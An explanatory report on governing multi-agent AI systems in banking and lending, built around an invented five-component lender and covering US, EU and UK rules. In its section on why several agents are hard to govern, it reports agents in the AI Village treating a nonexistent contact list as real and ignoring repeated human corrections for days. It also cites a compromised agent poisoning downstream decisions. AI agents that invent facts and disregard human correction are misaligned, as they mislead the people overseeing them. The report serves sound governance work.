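# Governing multi-agent AI systems in regulated finance

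## How several AI components work together inside a financial firm

A multi-agent AI system in a financial firm is a group of software components that together produce one result, such as a decision on a loan application. One component reads the applicant's documents, others estimate the credit risk and look for fraud, and another sends the offer. Banks, brokers and lenders have used statistical models for decades, but mostly one at a time, with employees carrying the results from step to step. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes a current shift from automating single predictions to automating the whole workflow, from gathering information to acting and monitoring the results.

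When AI components replace employees, someone has to decide how to combine the components' results, what the combined system may do without human involvement, and who is responsible when the result is wrong.

### Components, agents and systems

A component is any model, rule engine or agent whose output feeds a decision. Most components in a bank are not agents. A conventional credit-scoring model, for example, takes in a fixed set of figures, returns a number and stops. An agent instead chooses its own steps towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats.

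A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, does the planning. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, turns the model's text into actions (a database query, an email, a payment instruction) and feeds the results back to the model. A firm can also put an approval checkpoint in the harness.

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. The agents can do this through almost any channel, such as a structured request, a message in plain English or a file that both edit. This definition excludes components that aren't agents, such as scoring models and rule engines. In finance, a wider definition is more useful because these components can shape a loan decision as much as any agent does. Under that definition, a multi-agent system is two or more components whose outputs, shared data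 or delegated tasks jointly produce an outcome.

### An invented lender

Take an invented company that lends to small businesses and handles each application with five components:

- a document reader, built on a language model, which extracts revenue, debts and balances from bank statements and tax returns;
- a credit scorer, a statistical model that turns those figures into a probability of default;
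- a fraud checker, which compares the application with known patterns of forgery and stolen identity;
- a pricing agent, which proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term;
- an orchestrator, which assigns work to the other four, collects their results, and can send offers and release funds.

Only the orchestrator can take actions in the outside world that are hard to undo. For example, an incorrect credit score in a database has no outside effect until the orchestrator releases $80,000 based on it.

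The lender could connect these components in several ways. The simplest is a fixed pipeline, in which program code sets the order (read, score, check, price, offer) and no component can change it. A pipeline is easy to draw and test, but a wrong figure at the first stage still passes through all the later ones. Reid and colleagues list a fixed workflow first among their controls against spreading errors, because a firm should not use an autonomous agent for a task that does not need one.

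When an orchestrator directs specialist agents, the route varies from case to case. If the bank statements and tax return show different revenue, for example, the orchestrator might send the file back to the document reader and ask for a second fraud check before calling the pricing agent. This flexibility helps with unusual applications, but it also means that two similar businesses can take different paths to a decision, so a tester can't assume that what she found on one path holds for the other.

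Agents can also work as peers with nobody in charge. The pricing agent and the fraud checker, for example, might exchange messages until their answers stop changing. Research on trading has moved partly in this direction. Gong describes TradingAgents, a design that divides the work among collaborating analyst, trader and risk-management agents. When peers reach a decision by conversation, it can be very hard to tell afterwards which message determined it.

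An ensemble combines the outputs of several components, which need not be agents. For example, three credit scorers can rate the same application separately. A coordination rule, the stated procedure for turning several outputs into one decision, then combines their ratings by averaging, by majority or by giving one scorer a veto. Real systems mix these forms. The invented lender uses an orchestrator with specialists, and it could replace its single scorer with an ensemble without changing anything else.

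### What governance means, and why it attaches to the outcome

Governance of such a system means the rules, limits and records that bind its output, and a named person who answers for them. At the lender, a rule might forbid any offer while a fraud check is open. A limit might cap the amount that the orchestrator can release without an employee's approval. The records would show which component and version produced each figure behind a loan, and the head of lending would have to explain all of it to an examiner. An instruction to the pricing agent to keep rates below a cap does not count as governance, since nothing blocks a rate above the cap. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, similarly argues that, beyond an agent's capabilities, a bank has to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

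It can be hard to identify one person who is accountable for a financial firm's AI. In a 2024 survey by British regulators, 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). But most firms also reported three or more accountable persons or bodies.

The duties should attach to the firm's outcomes rather than to the soundness of each model, for two reasons. First, the customer deals with the firm. A business owner whose application fails never sees the components and did not choose them. Second, sound components can together produce an unsound decision. Suppose the document reader correctly copies $240,000 of annual revenue from a tax return, but the credit scorer, which ranks borrowers very well on monthly figures, treats it as monthly revenue. The lender then approves a loan to a business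 that it takes to be twelve times its real size. A duty that covered only individual models would miss this error, because both components pass their own tests.

Regulators still place responsibility at the level of the firm. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said the FCA would use its existing rules on senior managers and the treatment of consumers to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing. The law firm Burges Salmon likewise says in *An eye on AI in financial services* that the established standard is for firms to be accountable and liable.

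Regulators and financial firms differ on who should be responsible when AI is involved. In CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a University of Cambridge survey, the most common answer among regulators was the regulated institution, at 38%. Only 18% of financial firms agreed, and 35% of firms preferred to decide case by case.

Banks already have a practice for controlling the models they rely on, called model risk management. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, has people independent of the developers test each one before use, and monitors its performance afterwards. Banks also divide duties among three lines of defence. At the lender, the first line is the lending team, which owns and runs the system. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which set standards and challenge the lending team. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other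 two did their jobs.

Both arrangements work better for single models than for combinations of models. One validator may be assigned the credit scorer and another the document reader, leaving nobody to check the hand-off between them, where the annual figure became a monthly one. The obvious fix is to add the whole system to the inventory as a separate item to validate.

### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

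The most useful official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The agents' permissions vary widely, and a firm could report more than one kind of agent.

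| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is two. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The invented lender, whose orchestrator sends offers and releases money, would belong to a small minority. Drawing on the Financial Times, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in November, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), that among the largest institutions, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

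Other surveys give higher or lower numbers, mostly because their respondents and questions differ. CCAF found that 52% of 352 financial firms were using agentic AI in some form, with 29% still piloting it and only 23% further along. Use was higher among financial technology start-ups (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). CCAF collected the responses between October 2025 and January 2026, so they were already old by the end of 2026. Participation was voluntary, firms assessed themselves, and the sample included a relatively large number of smaller institutions.

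CIO Dive reports a much bolder claim from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents by June 2026 and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The two surveys probably define "autonomy" differently, since 93% is otherwise hard to reconcile with the British 2%. An agent that issues refunds under a fixed rule could count as autonomous in one survey and fall in the second row of the table in the other.

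Survey estimates of AI adoption depend as much on which firms are sampled as on how the questions are worded. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early-2025 survey in which 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted any kind of AI, alongside a figure of around 75% from the regulators' 2024 survey. Larger firms adopt AI sooner, so a sample with more of them will show higher adoption.

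Announcements deserve even more caution. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the trade body techUK, documents live deployments in fraud, customer operations, capital markets, insurance and payments, but a live system may only draft recommendations. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise some scepticism about adoption claims because the industry has no clear definition and no agreed way to measure the return. In *Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’*, Lipsky (2026) reports from an industry conference that the models are capable but banks lack the platforms and governance to run agentic systems safely.

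These surveys all count agents or agentic AI in general, and none gives a figure for multi-agent systems. The nearest evidence comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted some marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026. They found that organisations own many agents but rarely connect them deliberately. Coding tools are the main exception, since some start several worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Customer-facing systems sometimes have a router agent that passes a query to a specialist, but this is a single hand-off. Often only one agent is active at a time, and it receives the full original request, so there is little room for misunderstanding.

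CCAF found that 57% of firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. A lender that runs both on the same application already has two AI components contributing to one outcome, which fits the wider definition of a multi-agent system even if the lender doesn't call it one.

Financial firms are fairly clearly moving toward more autonomous AI, though the pace is uncertain. The FCA's *Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and constrained execution modules. Controls lag behind. DIGIT reports that 94% of the British firms surveyed had firmwide AI policies, but only around half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic system reviews. In the same survey, according to 凤凰网, just 24% of firms claimed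 a deep understanding of the AI systems they bought from outside suppliers.

### Why several agents are harder to govern than one

Reid and colleagues argue that governing a system of agents differs from governing each agent separately. Some failures arise only when agents interact. Some have no single faulty agent behind them, so a firm that inspects its agents one by one will find nothing wrong. An ordinary mistake by one agent can also spread and grow as others build on it. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

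One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. A second agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. None of this happened in a bank, and it is weak evidence of how often such errors would happen in one. But the same kind of error can occur wherever agents rely on a shared file that no one has checked. At the lender, the document reader might fill a blank revenue field with a plausible guess, and the pricing agent could not tell that guess from a figure on a tax return.

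Companies have always coordinated fallible people by limiting each person's permissions, separating the person who initiates a payment from the one who approves it, and keeping audit trails. Reid and colleagues think firms can extend these controls to agents. The controls fail where they depend on facts about people that aren't true of agents. An error can pass through a chain of agents before a supervisor has read the first alert. Copies of one agent share exactly the same flaws, whereas different loan officers make different mistakes. The threat of dismissal also doesn't deter agents as it does employees.

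Four practices become especially difficult when several agents work together. Attribution, which means tracing an outcome to the agents and people who caused it, is harder when each agent has information about only part of what happened. The log may be incomplete or hard to read, or the harm may have come from many individually reasonable steps, with no decisive one to find. Authorisation, which means ensuring that each agent acts within a mandate from someone entitled to give it, weakens when agents delegate. For example, the pricing agent is not allowed to send offers, but it can ask the orchestrator to send one, and the orchestrator may treat the request as already approved.

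Oversight weakens when reviewers face hundreds of approvals a day, because they begin to approve by reflex. Evaluation, which establishes whether a system is fit for purpose, has to cover behaviour that appears only when the agents run together.

How much a firm can do about any of this depends on who controls the other agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change, log or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agreed rules, such as a marketplace's terms, but each controls only its own agents. In open environments, there is no central authority, and an agent should distrust its counterparties until it can verify them. Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before and leaves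 a single firm with fewer of the controls.

The hypothetical lender belongs in the first tier even if it rents its language model from a supplier, because Reid and colleagues treat a firm and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. But the lender can leave that tier unintentionally if an applicant's accountant uses an AI agent to complete the form and answer the lender's queries. That agent becomes a sixth component of the system, which the lender cannot test, log or switch off and may not know about.

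## Which United States rules apply

None of the main US rules specifically covers systems in which several AI components make decisions together. A US bank has to work out its duties from guidance on statistical models, a newer document for bank examiners, and lending laws that predate the technology.

### The model risk guidance of April 2026

SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on model risk management for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion essay in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had trusted models that badly underestimated how much risks would move together under stress, and too few people had the independence to challenge them.

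On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and the OCC withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

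The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. In a footnote, the agencies also exclude generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for these tools. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a conventional machine-learning credit score.

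The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, but they can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner could not fault a bank merely for skipping a recommended validation, but could act if the bank then made reckless loans because nobody had tested the model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they are unusually exposed to model risk.

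Two passages are particularly useful for systems with several components. In the first, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies recommend that banks assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Aggregate risk includes interactions between models and their reliance on the same data. For instance, if a credit scorer and a fraud model both take revenue from one extraction, a single misread figure distorts both. In the second, the agencies warn that a sound model can carry high risk when someone misapplies it, as when the invented lender's scorer treats annual revenue as monthly. But both passages are about models, and the exclusion leaves hand-offs between agents outside them.

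In April the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on this missing part "in the near future", through a request for information covering model risk and, in particular, banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

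### The OCC's framework for examiners

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that routine bank examinations had begun to cover AI. In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

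The OCC followed on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). *Super Intelligence* is a framework that helps OCC examiners evaluate AI in ordinary banking business such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Under an executive order published in October 2026, US agencies now use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean what they previously called artificial intelligence, so the term does not imply superhuman ability.

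The framework places no formal requirements on banks. The OCC does not even expect them to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. In practice, it will probably still influence banks, because they typically comply closely with such documents, as Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. Compliance officers who know that examiners are reading the framework will want to read it too.

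The OCC writes that a bank's controls could become more intensive as the potential harm from an agent's failure or misuse grows. The bank may classify a use by its consequences, how much agency it hands over and the degree of human oversight, and need not consider how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

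The framework has sixteen control areas, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Two of the control areas appear twice.

| Pillar | Concern | Control areas |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Privacy; data governance; cybersecurity; compliance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
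| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and recovers | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

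Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives more detail on most of these areas. Under the first pillar, a bank may document an agent's intended and excluded uses, who may invoke it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For the invented lender's orchestrator, such a document might allow it to release up to $50,000 on an approved application but forbid it to change the approved terms.

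Human-in-the-loop means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means that a person monitors the system while it runs and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. At the lender, a loan officer who signs off on each offer is in the loop. A supervisor who watches offers go out on a screen is on the loop only if she can halt them in time. If the orchestrator releases funds within seconds and the lender can't recall them, she has no practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility and operating volume among the factors that a bank may use to choose between the two.

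The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, the relevant factors include the effect on customers, the financial impact, the system's autonomy, the breadth of its permissions, its interdependencies, and whether the bank can explain its results. On these factors, the orchestrator clearly ranks as higher risk than the document reader, even if the document reader uses a far more advanced model.

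"Interdependencies" is also the closest the risk assessment comes to covering interactions between agents. Operational resilience is a related area, since a bank's plans may cover outside agents that reach it through its own channels, such as the accountant's agent that fills in a loan application. But none of the sixteen control areas is about how agents work together, and the pillars refer to "the SI system or agent" in the singular. The framework does help by having a bank assess each use case, which can be larger than a model. If the lender defines its use case as "small-business lending" and not as "document extraction", the assessment covers all five components and the connections between them. An examiner can therefore ask about coordination, but has very little guidance on what to ask.

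### Fair-lending law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on grounds such as race, sex, religion, national origin or age. It covers business loans as well as consumer loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, which are in Regulation B.

Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either give the specific, principal reasons or explain that the applicant may ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or to meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The deadline is more flexible for businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue, which receive written reasons only if they ask.

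This duty is awkward to meet when a system has several components. Suppose the lender refuses a bakery's application after the fraud checker flags a mismatched address, the credit scorer returns a middling probability of default, and the orchestrator combines the two results. Regulation B makes no exception for complicated software, so the lender has to find out which factor drove the refusal. A language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards, but that explanation may not describe what happened.

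The law on disparate impact has changed substantially since April 2025. A practice has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but harms a protected group more than others. For example, a minimum time in business might exclude immigrant owners more often than others. Traditionally, a lender could defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in July the OCC removed the subject from its examinations. By mid-2026 the CFPB had changed Regulation B. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the bureau withdrew older advice that no longer fitted the new rule. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also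 stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

Rouzer (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the CFPB's rule reverses the ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and prohibits certain credit programmes that aim to reduce racial and other disparities. Rouzer is not a neutral source, because he writes for the National Consumer Law Center, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs in a suit against the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed that suit on 29 October. It is the second suit against the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

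The three changes do not alter the duty to give reasons or the ban on intentional discrimination. A lender would still be in serious legal trouble if its pricing agent guessed owners' ethnicity from their surnames and charged some of them more on that basis.

The end of federal enforcement does not remove the risk of a disparate-impact claim, because applicants can sue under the Act for up to five years after a violation. Without the regulation behind them, they would have to persuade a court that the Act bans discriminatory effects, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. An applicant refused in December 2026 could sue as late as 2031, by which time another administration may have rewritten the regulation again.

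Second, states have their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over claims that included disparate impact from its AI underwriting. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. According to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. If the court agrees, other states' rules may be vulnerable too. Until then, a lender with customers in several states would be unwise to stop measuring its approval gaps.

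### How the rules divide the lender

The hypothetical lender's charter determines whether the model guidance and the OCC's framework apply to it. Neither applies directly if it is a finance company rather than a bank, though a bank that funds or buys its loans may impose similar requirements by contract. Fair-lending law applies in either case.

If the lender is instead a national bank large enough for the model guidance to be relevant, its components are classified as follows.

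| Component | Model guidance | OCC examiner framework |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Outside, as generative AI | Inside |
| Credit scorer | Inside, as a statistical model | Relevant mainly as part of the wider lending use |
| Fraud checker | Inside if it estimates a probability with a statistical model; outside if it only matches fixed rules | Relevant mainly as part of the wider lending use, and more so if it can block applications by itself |
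| Pricing agent | Outside, as agentic AI | Inside |
| Orchestrator | Outside, as agentic AI | Inside, with the strongest case for strict controls |

The model guidance therefore covers the credit scorer but not the orchestrator. The scorer can only write a number into a database, while the orchestrator can send $80,000 to the wrong business, so the OCC's principle about consequences puts more emphasis on the orchestrator.

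The model guidance also covers only part of the workflow: it applies to the scorer but not the document reader. If the document reader passes annual revenue to a scorer that expects a monthly figure, the error distorts the score. The scorer's validator has grounds to investigate, because the guidance treats input quality as part of a model's risk. But neither document gives her authority over the document reader or requires the lender to validate the whole workflow.

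Some duties apply whatever technology a firm uses. The lender must give true reasons for a refusal, avoid intentional discrimination and, as a bank, operate in a safe and sound manner. Brokers have comparable duties, such as keeping records. The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule also requires them to have controls on orders before they reach an exchange. Morrison Foerster notes that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but may make it harder to work out how a requirement applies or to detect a breach.

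### Useful freedom or a gap

The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance because it allows responsible innovation. The critical essay in American Banker accepts part of this case. Regulators wrote SR 11-7 for deterministic statistical models, and banks that applied it rigidly to language models faced uncertainty that slowed careful deployment. A validator can compare a credit scorer's predicted defaults with the defaults that follow. It is much less obvious how to validate an agent that may take different steps on the same file tomorrow, or whose supplier updates the underlying model every few months. With technology changing this quickly, detailed rules issued in April 2026 might have needed rewriting by December.

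The essay criticizes the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and continuing monitoring. The new guidance does not settle who is responsible for a flawed decision that spreads from one agent to the next. To show the danger, the essay cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent poisoned 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. The essay gives no details of the test, so the figure is poor evidence of what would happen in a bank, though the argument doesn't depend on it.

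State attorneys general also see a gap and want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Others think existing powers already cover much of what is needed. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must address the risks of these systems even where regulators consider definitive guidance impractical. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, says examiners already have some of the tools they need. Both positions are consistent with the April footnotes, in which the agencies left agents to each bank's own governance and kept the power to act against unsafe practices.

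The November framework has narrowed the gap for national banks by suggesting that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for generative and agentic systems, once a bank adapts them to how fast those systems change and how unpredictable they are. The critics are still right about interactions, because the clearest federal advice on how components affect each other is the model guidance's passage on aggregate risk, which doesn't cover agents. A bank's freedom to design its own controls is also less valuable than it looks, because the bank can't know in advance whether an examiner will find them adequate.

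Examiners may have trouble formally criticising a bank even when they find a weakness. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher standard for criticising banks, warning that they could obstruct the oversight of AI risks. Under those policies, an examiner who finds that nobody has tested the hand-off between two agents needs a stronger case to formally criticise the bank.

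## Which rules apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Hong Kong

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a binding AI law that explicitly covers credit scoring. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Hong Kong rely mostly on general duties and guidance. None of the four has a binding financial rule specifically for several AI agents acting together.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

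The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, puts light duties or none on most others, and puts heavy duties on high-risk ones. An annex lists the high-risk uses, including evaluating the creditworthiness of people, but not companies. According to the Act's introductory text, a credit score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract, and scoring can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The annex exempts systems that detect financial fraud. It doesn't list trading algorithms, which have their own EU rules.

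Suppose the invented lender opens an office in Dublin. Most of its applicants are limited companies, and scoring a company falls outside the annex. But a self-employed plumber is a natural person, so scoring her is high-risk. Scoring a company partly on its director's personal credit history is probably high-risk too. If the lender uses one scorer for all applicants, it would probably be simplest to treat that scorer as high-risk throughout.

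A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work and poses no significant risk. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate matters such as their economic situation, as personal credit scoring does.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because the technical standards were late, and the 2026 revision moved the start for listed uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The date has already moved once, so a firm should check the consolidated text before setting a project plan. A system already in service on the start date is exempt from most of the duties until its design changes significantly, so the exemption is little help to a lender that replaces its language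 model every few months.

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, including foreseeable misuse, and test against measures set in advance |
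| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logs that help to identify risks and monitor operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it |
| 17 | Provider | Keep a written quality management system that covers testing, changes, incidents and staff responsibilities |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, check the input data it controls, keep logs for at least six months and tell the people affected |
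| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data after launch, including on interaction with other AI systems where relevant |

A bank that follows EU rules on internal governance satisfies most of Article 17, but it must still meet the requirements on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. Deployers of personal credit scoring systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

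Article 72 contains the Act's most direct rule on how AI systems affect each other. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their interaction with people or other systems. The technical documentation must describe any interaction with other AI systems. These rules would give the lender a reason to compare revenue figures on both sides of each hand-off. But the Act doesn't specify what to measure or when to intervene, and the words "where relevant" leave much of that judgement to the provider.

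### When a bank assembles a system from other firms' models

Few lenders will build every component themselves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a chain of delegation in which an institution relies on an agent, the agent relies on a language model, a data provider or another agent, and each of these depends on further suppliers.

Under the Act, a firm can put a system into service by building it for its own use. Suppose the lender rents a language model, buys a fraud checker, adds its own scorer and runs the combination on sole traders' applications. The lender is then both provider and deployer, and all the duties in the table apply to it. Its suppliers don't become providers of the lending system just because it contains their products.

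A lender that buys a finished scoring product is normally only the deployer. Under Article 25 it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the product or modifies it substantially. It also becomes the provider if it gives a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose, which could easily happen by accident. For example, if loan officers start asking a general-purpose assistant to rate sole traders' ability to repay, and the lender adopts this as its practice, it has probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

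The lender will need information from its suppliers to meet a provider's obligations. Article 25 requires a written agreement with most component suppliers on the information and technical access they will give. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to supply documentation to firms that build on those models. Neither duty requires a supplier to test its model alongside the lender's other components, so the lender has to do that itself.

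It is less clear whether five components count as one AI system or five. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition doesn't limit the number of models in a system, and the introductory text treats models as parts of systems. Many of the duties depend on a system's intended purpose. The lender assembled its workflow to decide on loans, and the document reader only feeds that decision, which suggests a single system. But the document reader's supplier may sell it separately for dozens of uses, and the annex distinguishes fraud detection from credit scoring even though lenders commonly run both on the same application.

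If the components count as five systems, the lender could argue that the high-risk duties apply only to those that assess credit, because the reader does only preparatory work and the fraud exemption covers the fraud checker. The reader would then fall outside those duties, much as it falls outside the American model guidance. If the components count as one system, the lender's risk management, logs and human oversight must also cover the hand-offs. The single-system reading seems stronger when one firm designs a workflow for one decision. Courts have had little occasion to decide the point because the high-risk duties have not started. A separately marketed fraud checker could still be its own system, and Article 72 would then cover its interaction with the lending system.

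In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's highest court considered a similar division of work under data protection law. It held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when granting or refusing credit. So a lender can't escape the rules on automated decisions simply by having one component produce the score and another send the refusal. New EU consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, let consumers ask for a person to explain and review an automated assessment of their creditworthiness.

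### What DORA adds for outside suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies, investment firms and most other regulated financial firms in the EU. It sets rules for managing technology failures and cyberattacks. A business lender without one of the relevant licences may not be covered.

A language model that a bank rents over the internet would normally count as a technology service under DORA. The bank must record the contract in a register, assess the supplier before signing and consider whether it would rely too heavily on one company. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank needs an exit plan, and the contract must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must then give notice of developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the service. An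 ordinary model update might not require this notice, so a bank should negotiate notice of updates separately.

DORA also requires firms to map the links and interdependencies between their technology assets. If the lender were licensed, its map might show that the document reader and the pricing agent use the same rented model. An outage of that model would stop both, and an update could change how both behave. DORA is mainly about security and continuity, so it is less helpful with a workflow that runs without interruption but misprices every loan.

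EU authorities directly oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many banks use language models through those clouds, but no specialist AI developer was on the list.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute. The main document on models for banks is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. It took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk.

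The PRA's definition of a model is wider than the one in the American guidance of April 2026. It covers qualitative as well as quantitative inputs and outputs. SS1/23 does not exclude generative or agentic AI, so it is hard to argue that a language model extracting figures from bank statements automatically falls outside SS1/23. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant controls to complex decision rules that are not models but materially affect business decisions. These could include a coordination rule that combines a fraud flag, a credit score and a proposed price. A bank's model inventory should help it identify interdependencies between models, but SS1/23 dates from 2023 and has no specific instructions for agents that delegate tasks to each other.

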